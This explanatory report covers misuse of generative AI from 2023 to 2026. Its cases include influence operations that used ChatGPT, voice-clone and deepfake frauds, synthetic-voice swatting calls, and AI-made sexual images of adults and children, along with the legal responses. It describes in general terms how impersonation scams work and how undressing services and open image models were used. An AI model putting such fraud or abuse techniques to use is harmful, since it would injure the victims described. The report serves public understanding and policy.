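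Reading either kind of article substantially increased agreement with its claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Ratings of the website's credibility hardly differed. Unlike most work on the 2023 cases, the study measured changes in opinion, but only among people whom the researchers had asked to read an article. It did not show how many people read DCWeekly of their own accord, how long the effect lasted, or whether the result holds for subjects other than Ukraine. Professional partisan writers had produced the older articles for other outlets, and the AI versions roughly matched them, so the operators gained volume and flexibility without an obvious loss of persuasiveness.

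Most of these articles probably served to make the site look like a real newspaper, so that readers who followed a link to one of its fabricated stories would see nothing odd. The campaign spread more than a dozen fabricated stories, mainly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one that said President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe these stories as "carefully crafted". The posts that reached the most people were therefore a small part of the site's output, and the 2.4-fold increase in that output can't explain why they spread.

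### How OpenAI rates an operation's impact

OpenAI did not begin publishing regular accounts of influence operations on its services until 2024. It rates the operations on a scale from Brookings, an American research institute. Ben Nimmo set out the scale in 2020 in *The Breakout Scale*. Investigators can seldom find out how an operation affected people's beliefs, so he proposed rating how far its material spreads, which outsiders can observe.

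| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream news coverage |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

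These ratings, often called measures of impact, are closer to measures of reach. Brookings itself counts it as an advantage that analysts don't have to measure changes in the targets' behaviour. A story can rank high because a minister denied it, even if nobody believed it. The scale can also miss operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral but has limits with others. A forged document that convinces one official might do great damage and still rank in Category One.

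OpenAI's early ratings of influence operations were low. Its first report on them, from May 2024, placed an Iranian operation in Category Two. The Atlas News' *Threat Intelligence Report Shows ChatGPT Use in Influence Operations* (2024) lists 10, 76 and 274 followers for the operation's accounts on three platforms. Later that year, OpenAI placed a Russian network of websites in Category Three because real organisations had partnered with some of them. The network later turned to short videos and combined several AI tools, but its audiences stayed small. Its main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers when OpenAI checked.

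### The operations that OpenAI reported in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that one group generated comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. The other criticised American tariffs. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) records that the operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logging in and managing interactions on several platforms. OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has a commercial interest in this debate. It acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns. The automation was more sophisticated than anything in the Wolf News case, but these accounts also struggled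 to find an audience.

An operation that OpenAI exposed in August tried harder to look respectable. It centred on the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. People in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute, but the articles on its website did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that investigators checked 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 had been taken from elsewhere on the internet. One page credited an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science.

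OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Typical posts got few views, but the connected Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The institute has disputed press coverage of the findings. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says the institute's statement did not address UNICEF's denial that it is a partner. The institute had built a plausible library by copying real scholarship, much as DCWeekly had built plausible news pages by copying before it used AI.

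The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, spread much further. The Iranian operation offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the accompanying emails. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the false names in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, the earliest from July 2025. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. That figure doesn't show how many people read the articles, though, and many of the stories attracted few comments or reactions.

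The same Iranian operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew little response. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. Since the people and the chatbot were the same in both cases, the articles probably did better because editors accepted them and gave them an existing readership. Across the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years, OpenAI similarly found that material in real media outlets tended to travel further than posts from fake accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). AI may still have helped the articles get past the editors. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DCWeekly, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language that read as authentic.

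OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five, the first time it had disrupted one at that level. The company named it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly led a research organisation called the Social Research Center. The operation worked across Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The operators said that in May 2026 they sent schools in Lima an email forged to look like it came from the education authorities. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Peruvian and Polish newspapers carried matching stories, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

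Fake audio also drew official attention. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a clip in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. Its denial shows that the rumour had spread far enough to worry officials, but not how many people in La Paz believed it.

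Much of this work did not involve AI. OpenAI said that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and that in most cases it had not seen them use its models to make campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Much of what the Social Research Center published was original research by employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's view that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

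The Category Five rating is a first only among the operations that OpenAI has caught and rated. DCWeekly's yacht story would probably have qualified in 2023 under Nimmo's definitions, since members of Congress repeated it. The higher rating doesn't measure how much more persuasive AI became in three years. The internal reports are also a poor guide to the operation's success, because the operators had an incentive to impress their superiors. Bot Mutiny notes OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

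## How were cloned voices and faces used to steal money and frighten people?

Most propagandists struggled to find an audience in 2023, but a fraudster needs to convince only one person, and only until the money has gone. Voice cloning seemed well suited to fraud, as did face-swapping software, which puts one person's face on another's in a video. Reports soon appeared of people who had paid a stranger, thinking they were helping someone they knew. In many of these reports, the only evidence that AI was used is that the victim recognised the voice.

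### How an impersonation fraud works

Fraudsters were posing as relatives in trouble long before voice cloning was on sale. The FBI was already warning about this "grandparent scam" in 2012. The fraudster picks a victim who has savings and a relative they would pay to protect, then gathers enough personal detail to pass as that relative. Fraud against companies is similar, but the fraudster poses as a manager and targets an employee who can make payments.

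In October 2023 someone phoned a resident of Gander, a town in Newfoundland, and posed as a grandchild who needed bail money. A second man said he was the grandchild's lawyer, and a third person came to the house for the cash. According to the RCMP (2023), Canada's federal police, the victim then got another call saying that the charges were now more serious and more money was needed. The victim checked the story, went to the police, and helped them arrest the man who came for the second payment.

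Fraudsters use urgency and secrecy to stop victims from making such checks. The local broadcaster VOCM (2025) reported that in an earlier Newfoundland fraud, callers warned people that a court had imposed a gag order and told them to lie if anyone asked what the money was for. Victims usually pay in a form that is hard to reverse, such as cash, a bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

AI mainly changed the phone call. An impostor without a cloned voice has to keep the relative's part short and hope that sobbing or a bad line will explain why the voice sounds wrong. From a recording, perhaps a social media video, software can generate the few sentences the relative needs to say, and an accomplice can do the rest of the talking. AI can also help with research and scripts, but it can't collect an envelope from a victim's house, so the people police catch are often couriers, who may not know how the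 callers produced the voice. A victim who hangs up and phones the relative on a known number will usually expose the fraud, even if the imitation was good.

### The calls in Arizona and Newfoundland

Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona, the victim in the best-known case, paid nothing. Gizmodo reported that she answered a call from an unknown number on 20 January 2023. She heard what she took to be her teenage daughter Brianna pleading for her life, and then a man threatened to hurt Brianna unless he received $50,000, according to The Independent's *Mother testifies about fearing her daughter was kidnapped after AI voice scam*. DeStefano told a Senate panel in June that the callers wanted her to bring the money in cash and get into a van with a bag over her head. Before she could comply, she heard from her husband, who was with Brianna, Courthouse News reports.

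The use of AI in the DeStefano call is a presumption based on her recognizing the voice, because nobody has published a recording or identified the callers or their software. The witness list for the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) nevertheless describes her as the victim of an "AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam", and Courthouse News called the voice a convincing clone.

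People had reported similar experiences before voice cloning became easy. In *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, Schildhorn (2023), a Philadelphia lawyer, described a fraudulent call in February 2020 from a voice that sounded like his son's. He may have heard an early clone or a human impostor. Cloning software existed by then, but it took more skill to use than the services that went on sale in 2023.

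The Newfoundland frauds led to a conviction. On 28 February 2023 a resident of St. John's reported a call from a supposed grandchild, then another from a supposed official who wanted payment for the grandchild's release. More than a dozen similar reports followed. The Royal Newfoundland Constabulary's *RNC Make an Arrest Following Fraud Operation in St. John’s* (2023) records that officers arrested Charles Gillen, a 23-year-old from Ontario, at the city's airport on 2 March. Days later they laid 27 more charges over seven other events, according to *RNC Take Additional Action with Investigation of Fraud Scheme* (2023).

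Gillen pleaded guilty to a reduced list of 14 fraud charges in November 2025. He had collected more than C$100,000 from more than a dozen people in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia. VOCM reports that the victims were aged 70 to 88 and each withdrew between a few thousand dollars and C$35,000.

The case became a common example of voice cloning, but the police statements from March 2023 don't mention AI. In June, the Royal Newfoundland Constabulary's *RNC Warn of Return of Grandparent Scam to the Province* (2023) attributed the fraud to a criminal network relying on "sophisticated research and technology". That phrase could refer to cloned voices or to software that displays a false phone number. The prosecution didn't settle whether the callers used AI, because it didn't deal with who had made the calls.

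In the Gander case, the RCMP said only that they believed the caller had used technology to mimic the grandchild. Police were later more definite in their general warnings. The Royal Newfoundland Constabulary's *RNC Warns of Ongoing Grandparent Scam*, from October 2025, says that fraudsters use AI to disguise their voices. In the case behind that warning, as in Arizona, the evidence was that a woman heard what she believed was a relative pleading in the background. She reached her grandson before the fraudster got the money.

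### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

Experiments show that a cloned voice could have fooled these victims, but not that one did. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, in English or Mandarin. Listeners correctly identified 73% of the synthetic clips, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The speech software was already dated, so people would probably have done worse against the best tools of 2023.

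Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) later tested clones of particular people in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. When participants compared a clone with a recording of the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or synthetic, they correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time. The first result matters more for family fraud, because a victim who hears "Mom, help me" is trying to recognise the speaker and has little reason to suspect that the voice is synthetic.

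Lavan and colleagues compared 40 human voices with 40 synthetic ones in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). Some of the synthetic voices were clones of real people, and others were generic voices that copied no particular person. Listeners judged the real voices to be human 62% of the time, the clones 58% and the generic voices 41%. At those rates, someone who heard equal numbers of real voices and clones would have been right about 52% of the time (62% for the real voices and 42% for the clones), compared with 50% by guessing at random.

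A cloned voice might be easier or harder to detect in a real fraudulent call than in these experiments. The listeners heard strangers, whereas a mother knows her daughter's voice well and might notice a wrong accent or turn of phrase. But the listeners were calm and knew that some of the voices were fake. A frightened parent gets no such warning, and a phone line removes some of the detail that might reveal a clone.

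### Video calls in Baotou and Hong Kong

Some victims thought they had seen someone they knew, as well as heard them. On 20 April 2023, a businessman surnamed Guo transferred 4.3 million yuan (about $612,000) from a company account after a video call from someone who appeared to be a friend. China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023) reports that police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, worked with the bank to halt 3.37 million yuan of the payment, about 78%. In May, police were still trying to recover the other 931,600 yuan.

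The evidence for AI is stronger here than in the Arizona case because police said the caller used face-swapping software, according to The Star's *‘Deepfake’ scam in China fans worries over AI-driven fraud* (2023). However, the public accounts do not say how investigators established this, and no one has released the video. TechNode's *Face swapping fraud sparks AI powered crime fears in China* (2023) reports that the fraudster had also stolen the friend's account on the messaging service WeChat, so the call came from a contact Guo already trusted. This case alone does not show whether a text message from that account would have been enough without a video call.

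Nine months later, fraudsters used fake video to steal about 40 times as much. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, purportedly from the chief financial officer in London, proposing a confidential transaction. He suspected fraud, but put his doubts aside after joining a video conference in which he seemed to see the financial officer and several colleagues. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million).

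Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake, and Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. Police believed the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from publicly available videos of the staff. The fake figures gave the employee instructions but did not hold a real conversation with them. AI's role is well supported, since police investigated and the company agreed, although the public has had to rely on their descriptions.

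The Hong Kong fraudsters stole about 40 times as much as was stolen in Baotou, mainly because they had found an employee who could move a large company's money and was used to following instructions from senior staff. The larger loss doesn't show that the software had improved by a similar amount, and a recorded meeting is in some ways easier to fake than the live call that police described in Baotou. The fake meeting did seem to make a difference, though, since the employee had distrusted the written message.

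### Fake celebrity advertisements

Fraudsters also used the faces of public figures their victims were likely to trust. In July 2023 a video on Facebook appeared to show Martin Lewis, a British journalist known for his personal finance advice, recommending an investment linked to Elon Musk. Lewis said the video was fake. The video is better evidence than a victim's memory of a phone call because it survives and Lewis can say whether he recorded it.

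Lewis had already sued Facebook in 2018 over fraudulent advertisements that used his name and photograph, and settled the following year. AI let fraudsters try the same trick with a moving, speaking likeness. A video may be more convincing than a photograph with an invented quotation, but the case doesn't show how many more people it persuaded to invest.

A later Canadian case shows how such an advertisement can lead to a loss. CTV News' *Guelph senior loses $15K to deepfake scam* reports that an 80-year-old man clicked on a Facebook advertisement in which Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, appeared to promote a mutual fund. A chat window opened, and someone persuaded him to invest. He sent more than $15,000 over the next week by electronic transfer and credit card. Police described the fraud as a deepfake, but the fake premier only brought him to the chat. The persuasion that followed lasted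 for days and could have worked much the same way after an advertisement without AI.

### The Torswats calls

In April 2023 Vice exposed a person using the name Torswats who sold threatening calls. The calls were a form of swatting, which means reporting a fake emergency to send armed police to someone's home or school. Torswats charged $75 to close a school and $50 for a call that would lead police to handcuff the victim and search the house. A 16-year-old boy was charged with making a threat of terrorism for allegedly ordering the threats against his high school in Dubuque, Iowa.

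Torswats had posted at least 35 recordings of calls on the messaging service Telegram, and in all but two the voice sounded synthetic to Vice's reporter. The voice also answered emergency operators' questions in close to real time. A spokesman for the Dubuque police confirmed that the caller there had used "an automated or synthesized voice".

This is good evidence of computer-generated speech, but not necessarily of generative AI. Vice could not determine whether the caller used an AI tool or the kind of text-to-speech program that has existed for decades. The caller also had no need to clone anyone's voice, because the operator did not have to recognise the speaker.

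Prosecutors later identified the caller as Alan W. Filion, a 17-year-old from Lancaster, California, whose aliases included "Torswats," according to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024). Filion admitted in a plea agreement that he made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024. The department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* says that in some cases officers entered homes with weapons drawn and detained the people inside. Filion pleaded guilty to four of the threats, including one to a religious institution in Florida and one to a high school in Washington State. On 11 February 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the department's *United States v. Filion* (2025).

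The sentencing announcement does not mention a synthetic voice, and Filion's crime did not depend on one. He made 375 calls in about 17 months, or roughly 22 a month, which one person could easily make by speaking, although Vice suggested that the technology let him make threats at scale with little effort. Torswats also posted a call that he said he had made in his own voice, using much the same script. The clearer benefit of a synthetic voice was that he could publish recordings as advertisements without revealing how he sounded.

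### Official warnings and the losses they could not measure

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, warned in March 2023 that fraudsters were using AI to improve family emergency scams. It said a scammer needed only a short clip of someone's voice from the internet and a cloning program, and it advised people to call the relative back on a number they knew was the relative's. In November the FTC offered a $25,000 prize for ideas to protect people from cloned voices. The FBI's main warning about synthetic media that year, issued in June, was about sexual extortion with altered pictures.

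Neither the FTC nor the FBI knew how much money criminals were stealing with the help of AI. For 2022, the FTC recorded more than 5,100 reports of people who lost money to callers posing as friends or relatives, with losses above $11 million. For 2023, it put losses to impostors of all kinds at $2.7 billion, and the FBI counted $12.5 billion in losses to internet crime. These totals did not separate scams that used a cloned voice from those that used a human one, or emails written by a chatbot from those typed by a criminal, so a rise in the totals could not show that AI had caused it.

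The FBI first published a separate figure in its report on 2025, which came out in April 2026. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) had received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives this breakdown:

| Type of fraud | Reported losses in complaints that mentioned AI |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million |
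| Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a manager or supplier | $30.3 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | $19.5 million |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $19.0 million |
| Breach of personal data | $18.8 million |
| Employment fraud | Almost $13 million |
| Calls from a supposed relative in distress | More than $5 million |
| All complaints that mentioned AI | $893.3 million |

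Investment fraud accounted for about 71% of the losses but only 4,356 of the complaints, with an average loss of about $145,000. Calls from supposed relatives, the kind of fraud that made voice cloning notorious in 2023, accounted for less than 1% of the losses. These calls also frighten people, as DeStefano's case shows, and some families may be too embarrassed to report a loss. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39%.

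IC3 treats AI as a "descriptor", a label for the medium or tool behind a crime that it adds alongside the ordinary fraud category. It applies the label only when the person complaining mentions AI, so it misses cases in which the victim did not notice a cloned voice or a machine-written message. It could also include cases in which criminals didn't use AI, because a victim may wrongly suspect a deepfake or mention AI because a fake investment company promised profits from an AI trading program.

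The FBI believes its figure is too low. Investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion in total, and the FBI takes the gap between this and the $632 million as a sign that many victims did not realise AI was involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* repeats the argument. But the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters had not used AI. An undercount is still likely because machine-written text is difficult to recognise, but these numbers can't show how large it is.

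AI-related complaints accounted for about 2% of the million or so that the FBI received in 2025, and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* confirms that the FBI's report for 2025 was the first in the series with a section on AI, so there is no earlier official figure for comparison. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, was still citing the 22,000 complaints in December 2026. The FBI's next annual report will allow the first comparison between years, though a rise could be partly due to victims having learned to suspect AI.

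## How was AI used to make sexual images of real people and of children?

A fake sexual image can humiliate the person it shows even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, whereas a phone scam with a cloned voice works only if someone believes the voice. Sexual images of children are also illegal to own in many countries, whether or not they deceive anybody. Pictures and websites often stay online long enough for analysts to count them, so the 2023 figures for this kind of misuse are better than those for phone fraud, though each figure covers only the places analysts searched.

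### One forum in September 2023

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and works to get it removed. Its analysts first saw AI-generated CSAM in the spring of 2023. That autumn they examined one forum on the dark web, which hides its users' identities and which search engines do not index. According to the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), users posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in September.

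Of the 20,254 images posted, the IWF set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly lawful. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing the other 11,108, or about 28 seconds per image, and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. That is 27% of the images they assessed and 15% of all those posted.

Of the criminal images, 2,562 were realistic enough to count legally as "pseudo-photographs". The other 416 resembled drawings or cartoons, which fall under a separate law with shorter prison sentences. The analysts put 22% of the pseudo-photographs from this forum in the most severe of three categories, close to the 20% for all the material the IWF had found in 2022.

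These percentages may not hold elsewhere, because this forum's users preferred milder images and images of girls, and a few regular contributors had posted large batches. The IWF also stressed that AI images were a small part of what such forums contained. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* reports that its hotline found criminal AI images at only 51 web addresses in all of 2023. In 2022, the hotline had found abuse material of all kinds on more than 255,000 web pages. The 51 addresses exclude the forum study, and a single address can hold one image or thousands.

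### The "undressing" business

Sexual deepfakes of adults were already common. Indicator's *Synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery* summarises Catherine Han and colleagues' study of MrDeepFakes, then the largest website for sexual deepfakes. In November 2023 the site, which has since closed, held 43,000 videos with a combined 1.5 billion views. Nine in ten videos named the people they showed, so the researchers could identify 3,803 people. The ten most targeted celebrities each appeared in 400 to 900 videos.

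Undressing services extended this abuse to people who were not famous. These websites and apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a Graphika study, identified 34 providers whose websites drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. That figure is a web-traffic company's estimate. It may count people more than once if they visited several of the sites, and not every visitor necessarily made an image.

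Some providers stated openly what they sold, while others posed as AI art services. Much like online shops, they paid popular social media accounts to promote them and rewarded customers who recruited others. Lakatos counted 1,280 posts and comments containing referral links on Reddit and X in 2022, and more than 32,100 in the first nine months of 2023, about 25 times as many. Many of the accounts showed signs of automation, so the increase is a better measure of advertising than of demand. At least one advertisement on X presented the service as a tool for harassment.

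Customers often got a few pictures free and then paid for more, in many cases by card through mainstream payment companies. They didn't need technical skill or a computer that could run an image model.

### The school cases in Almendralejo and Westfield

In September 2023, parents in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that fake nude pictures of their daughters, about 20 girls in all, were circulating among local children. Some of the pictures had reached pornographic websites by the time the parents found out, according to The Irish Times' *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images in landmark sanction* (2025).

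A youth court in Badajoz later convicted 15 minors of creating child abuse images and of offences against the victims' moral integrity. *Spain court sentences 15 schoolchildren for spreading AI-generated naked images of classmates* (Muzaffar, 2024) reported that each received a year's probation and had to attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology. The court found that they had taken the girls' faces from social media profiles, used AI applications to combine them with naked bodies, and shared the results in two WhatsApp groups. Few other cases from 2023 have a court finding that confirms both what was done and that AI was used.

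Spain's data protection agency also fined one person €2,000 for distributing pictures that included the faces of real minors. It cut the fine to €1,200 after the person admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily, as Calero reported for Reuters. One father thought the fine far too small. Miriam Al Adib, a mother who had publicised the case, told reporters that she was satisfied with the court's ruling and wanted the boys to be educated.

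In October 2023, tenth-grade girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey reported that boys had made and shared fake sexual images of them. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) describes a lawsuit alleging that one boy copied photographs from the girls' social media accounts, altered them with an AI app and shared them in a Snapchat group. The school called the girls to the office by name over the intercom. It told one mother, Dorota Mani, that it had suspended the accused boy for one or two days.

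The public evidence is weaker than in Almendralejo. Mani and her daughter Francesca had not seen the images, and ABC News could not confirm that they existed. But the principal described the deepfakes to parents as a "very serious incident" and said the school believed any images had been deleted.

New Jersey 101.5 reported that police had confirmed nobody would face criminal charges. One girl's family then sued the boy's family in federal court for $150,000 per image. The boy's lawyer argued that no state or federal law prohibited such deepfakes. But experts told ABC News that New Jersey's strict laws on sexual depictions of minors covered fake ones, so the conduct may have been illegal even though nobody was charged.

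Other American schools were also unsure what to do. When a detective asked an assistant principal at Issaquah High School, near Seattle, why she had not reported fakes of 14- and 15-year-old girls, she replied by asking what she was supposed to report. A school board in Beverly Hills approved expelling five pupils within weeks of a similar discovery in February 2024. By 2026 prosecutors in Pennsylvania were treating such pictures as child abuse images. Two boys there admitted that, at 14, they had made 59 of them, and a court put both on probation, according to WHYY's *Pa. teens get probation after using AI to create fake nudes* (2026).

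### Extortion with altered photographs

Sexual extortion, or sextortion, usually begins when an offender persuades or forces someone to send an intimate picture. The offender then threatens to show it to the victim's family or friends unless the victim pays or sends more pictures. With an undressing service, the offender can skip the first step and start from an ordinary photograph.

In June 2023 the FBI warned in *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* that since April it had seen an "uptick" in victims reporting sexual fakes made from their social media posts, video chats or pictures they had sent. Offenders typically used the fakes to demand money, gift cards or real sexual images. The victims included children, and many did not know that anyone had copied their photographs until someone else told them.

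In its warning, the FBI did not give the number of victims or explain how it established that the pictures were synthetic. A victim who never posed for such a picture is still a good witness that it is fake, as Martin Lewis was with the fake investment video. It is harder to tell from the picture alone whether the offender used a generative model or older editing software.

### Abuse images in a training set

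Developers train image models on enormous collections of pictures and captions from the web. One of the largest public collections, LAION-5B, was a list of more than five billion links compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the collection linked to many hundreds of known abuse images. Thiel's team at Stanford University compared the pictures' digital fingerprints with lists kept by child protection organisations, and used software to find further candidates. The researchers viewed no abuse content, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing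 house for such reports, and a Canadian organisation confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008.

LAION withdrew the collection at once. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION (2024) later checked the collection against more than 16 million fingerprints and removed 2,236 links (about one in 2.6 million), including the 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. But the bound applies only to material that child protection organisations already knew about, because the fingerprint lists did not cover unreported abuse images.

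The finding does not show that these images gave the models their ability to produce abuse material. So few pictures among billions may have made little difference, and removing them from the list did not change models that developers had already trained. Including the pictures harmed the children in them regardless of its effect on the models, because developers used the record of their abuse to build a product.

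### Why open-weight models mattered more here

People who wanted sexual pictures of children had a much stronger reason than fraudsters or propagandists to avoid hosted models, because asking for such pictures reveals a crime in itself. When someone asks a hosted chatbot for a polite letter from a bank, the operator can't tell why they want it.

In early 2023, downloadable text models were clearly worse than GPT-4, but downloadable image models could already produce convincing photographs on a home computer. The IWF found that offenders overwhelmingly favoured open models and could legally obtain all the software they needed. Its analysts judged the most convincing results indistinguishable from real photographs, although one said that most fakes were still quite simple to spot.

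Lakatos also thought the main cause of the growth in undressing services was that open models had become better and more accessible. A provider could run one cheaply and sell its output to people who could not have installed it themselves. This is an analyst's judgement, but it fits the timing, since good downloadable image models appeared in the second half of 2022.

Downloaded copies of a model cannot be recalled, but Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could at least stop distributing versions that lacked safeguards and that people often used for abuse. Hosting a model instead of releasing it for download offers little protection if the operator allows the abuse. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, criticises Grok, the hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for altering pictures of people, including children, to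 show them in bathing suits, a use that was widely promoted.

### What the pictures do to people

In the school cases, the evidence of harm comes mainly from the families. The father in Almendralejo who objected to the fine said that his daughter had been open and confident before the pictures circulated, when she was 14, but that two years later she was afraid of looking at her phone or meeting someone who had seen them. He said she and her parents had needed therapy. Another mother said that girls had kept quiet about their anxiety attacks because they feared people would blame them. Child protection experts told Singer that such pictures can also threaten victims' reputations, physical safety, and college and job prospects.

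In a survey published by the child safety organisation Thorn in March 2025, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, conservatively estimates that this is about a million teenagers. The true share could be higher, since some victims never learn that a picture exists, or lower if some respondents were mistaken.

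Offenders used the likenesses of real children in many AI-generated abuse images, including children whose abuse was already on record, famous children and children they knew. The IWF nevertheless found forum users who claimed that such images were ethical because they involved no real child. Survivors trying to have old pictures removed may now find new ones that show acts that never happened.

Some also argue that the images encourage abuse. The IWF cites a survey by the Finnish organisation Protect Children in which 37% of respondents said they had sought direct contact with a child after viewing abuse material. But the survey covered abuse material in general, and it can't separate the effect of viewing it from the inclinations that led people to view it.

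Synthetic images also complicate police work. Detectives may spend time searching for a child who does not exist, although the IWF considered this unlikely with its own referrals, which require details such as a name or school. Offenders have also claimed that genuine evidence of abuse came from an AI model, a tactic that the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes as a "deepfake defence".

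### Which acts were crimes?

In 2023 the law was stricter on sexual images of children than on those of adults. The table compares three acts under the law of England and Wales and US federal law.

| Act | England and Wales, October 2023 | US federal law, October 2023 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a realistic sexual image of a child | Crime, even if the child was invented | Crime if it showed an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct; images of invented children fell mainly under obscenity law | Since May 2025, US law also covers nude fakes of a child published to humiliate or harass |
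| Sharing a sexual fake of an adult without consent | No specific crime | No crime, though some states had laws | Crime in England and Wales since January 2024, and under US federal law since May 2025 |
| Making such a fake of an adult without sharing it | No specific crime | No crime | Parliament created an offence for England and Wales in 2025; the US act of that year covers publication and threats |

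A picture of a naked minor does not always meet the definition of "sexually explicit conduct", which helps explain the dispute in New Jersey. The state passed its own law against deceptive deepfakes in April 2025, after Francesca Mani campaigned for one.

British law also had gaps. A 2015 act made it a crime to possess a manual on abusing children, but its definition of a manual left out advice on making pseudo-photographs. The IWF also found it unclear whether anyone could be prosecuted for possessing a model adapted to produce abuse images. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a model.

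In 2023 the IWF wondered whether judges would be lenient when no child had been physically harmed. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison. He had used software with AI functions to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, some of them for paying customers. He had also encouraged other men to rape children, so his sentence doesn't show what a court would impose for the images alone.

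### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main American response was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025. Its ban on knowingly publishing real or synthetic intimate images without consent took effect immediately, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms must also offer a way to request the removal of such images, and remove them and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), which has begun enforcing these requirements.

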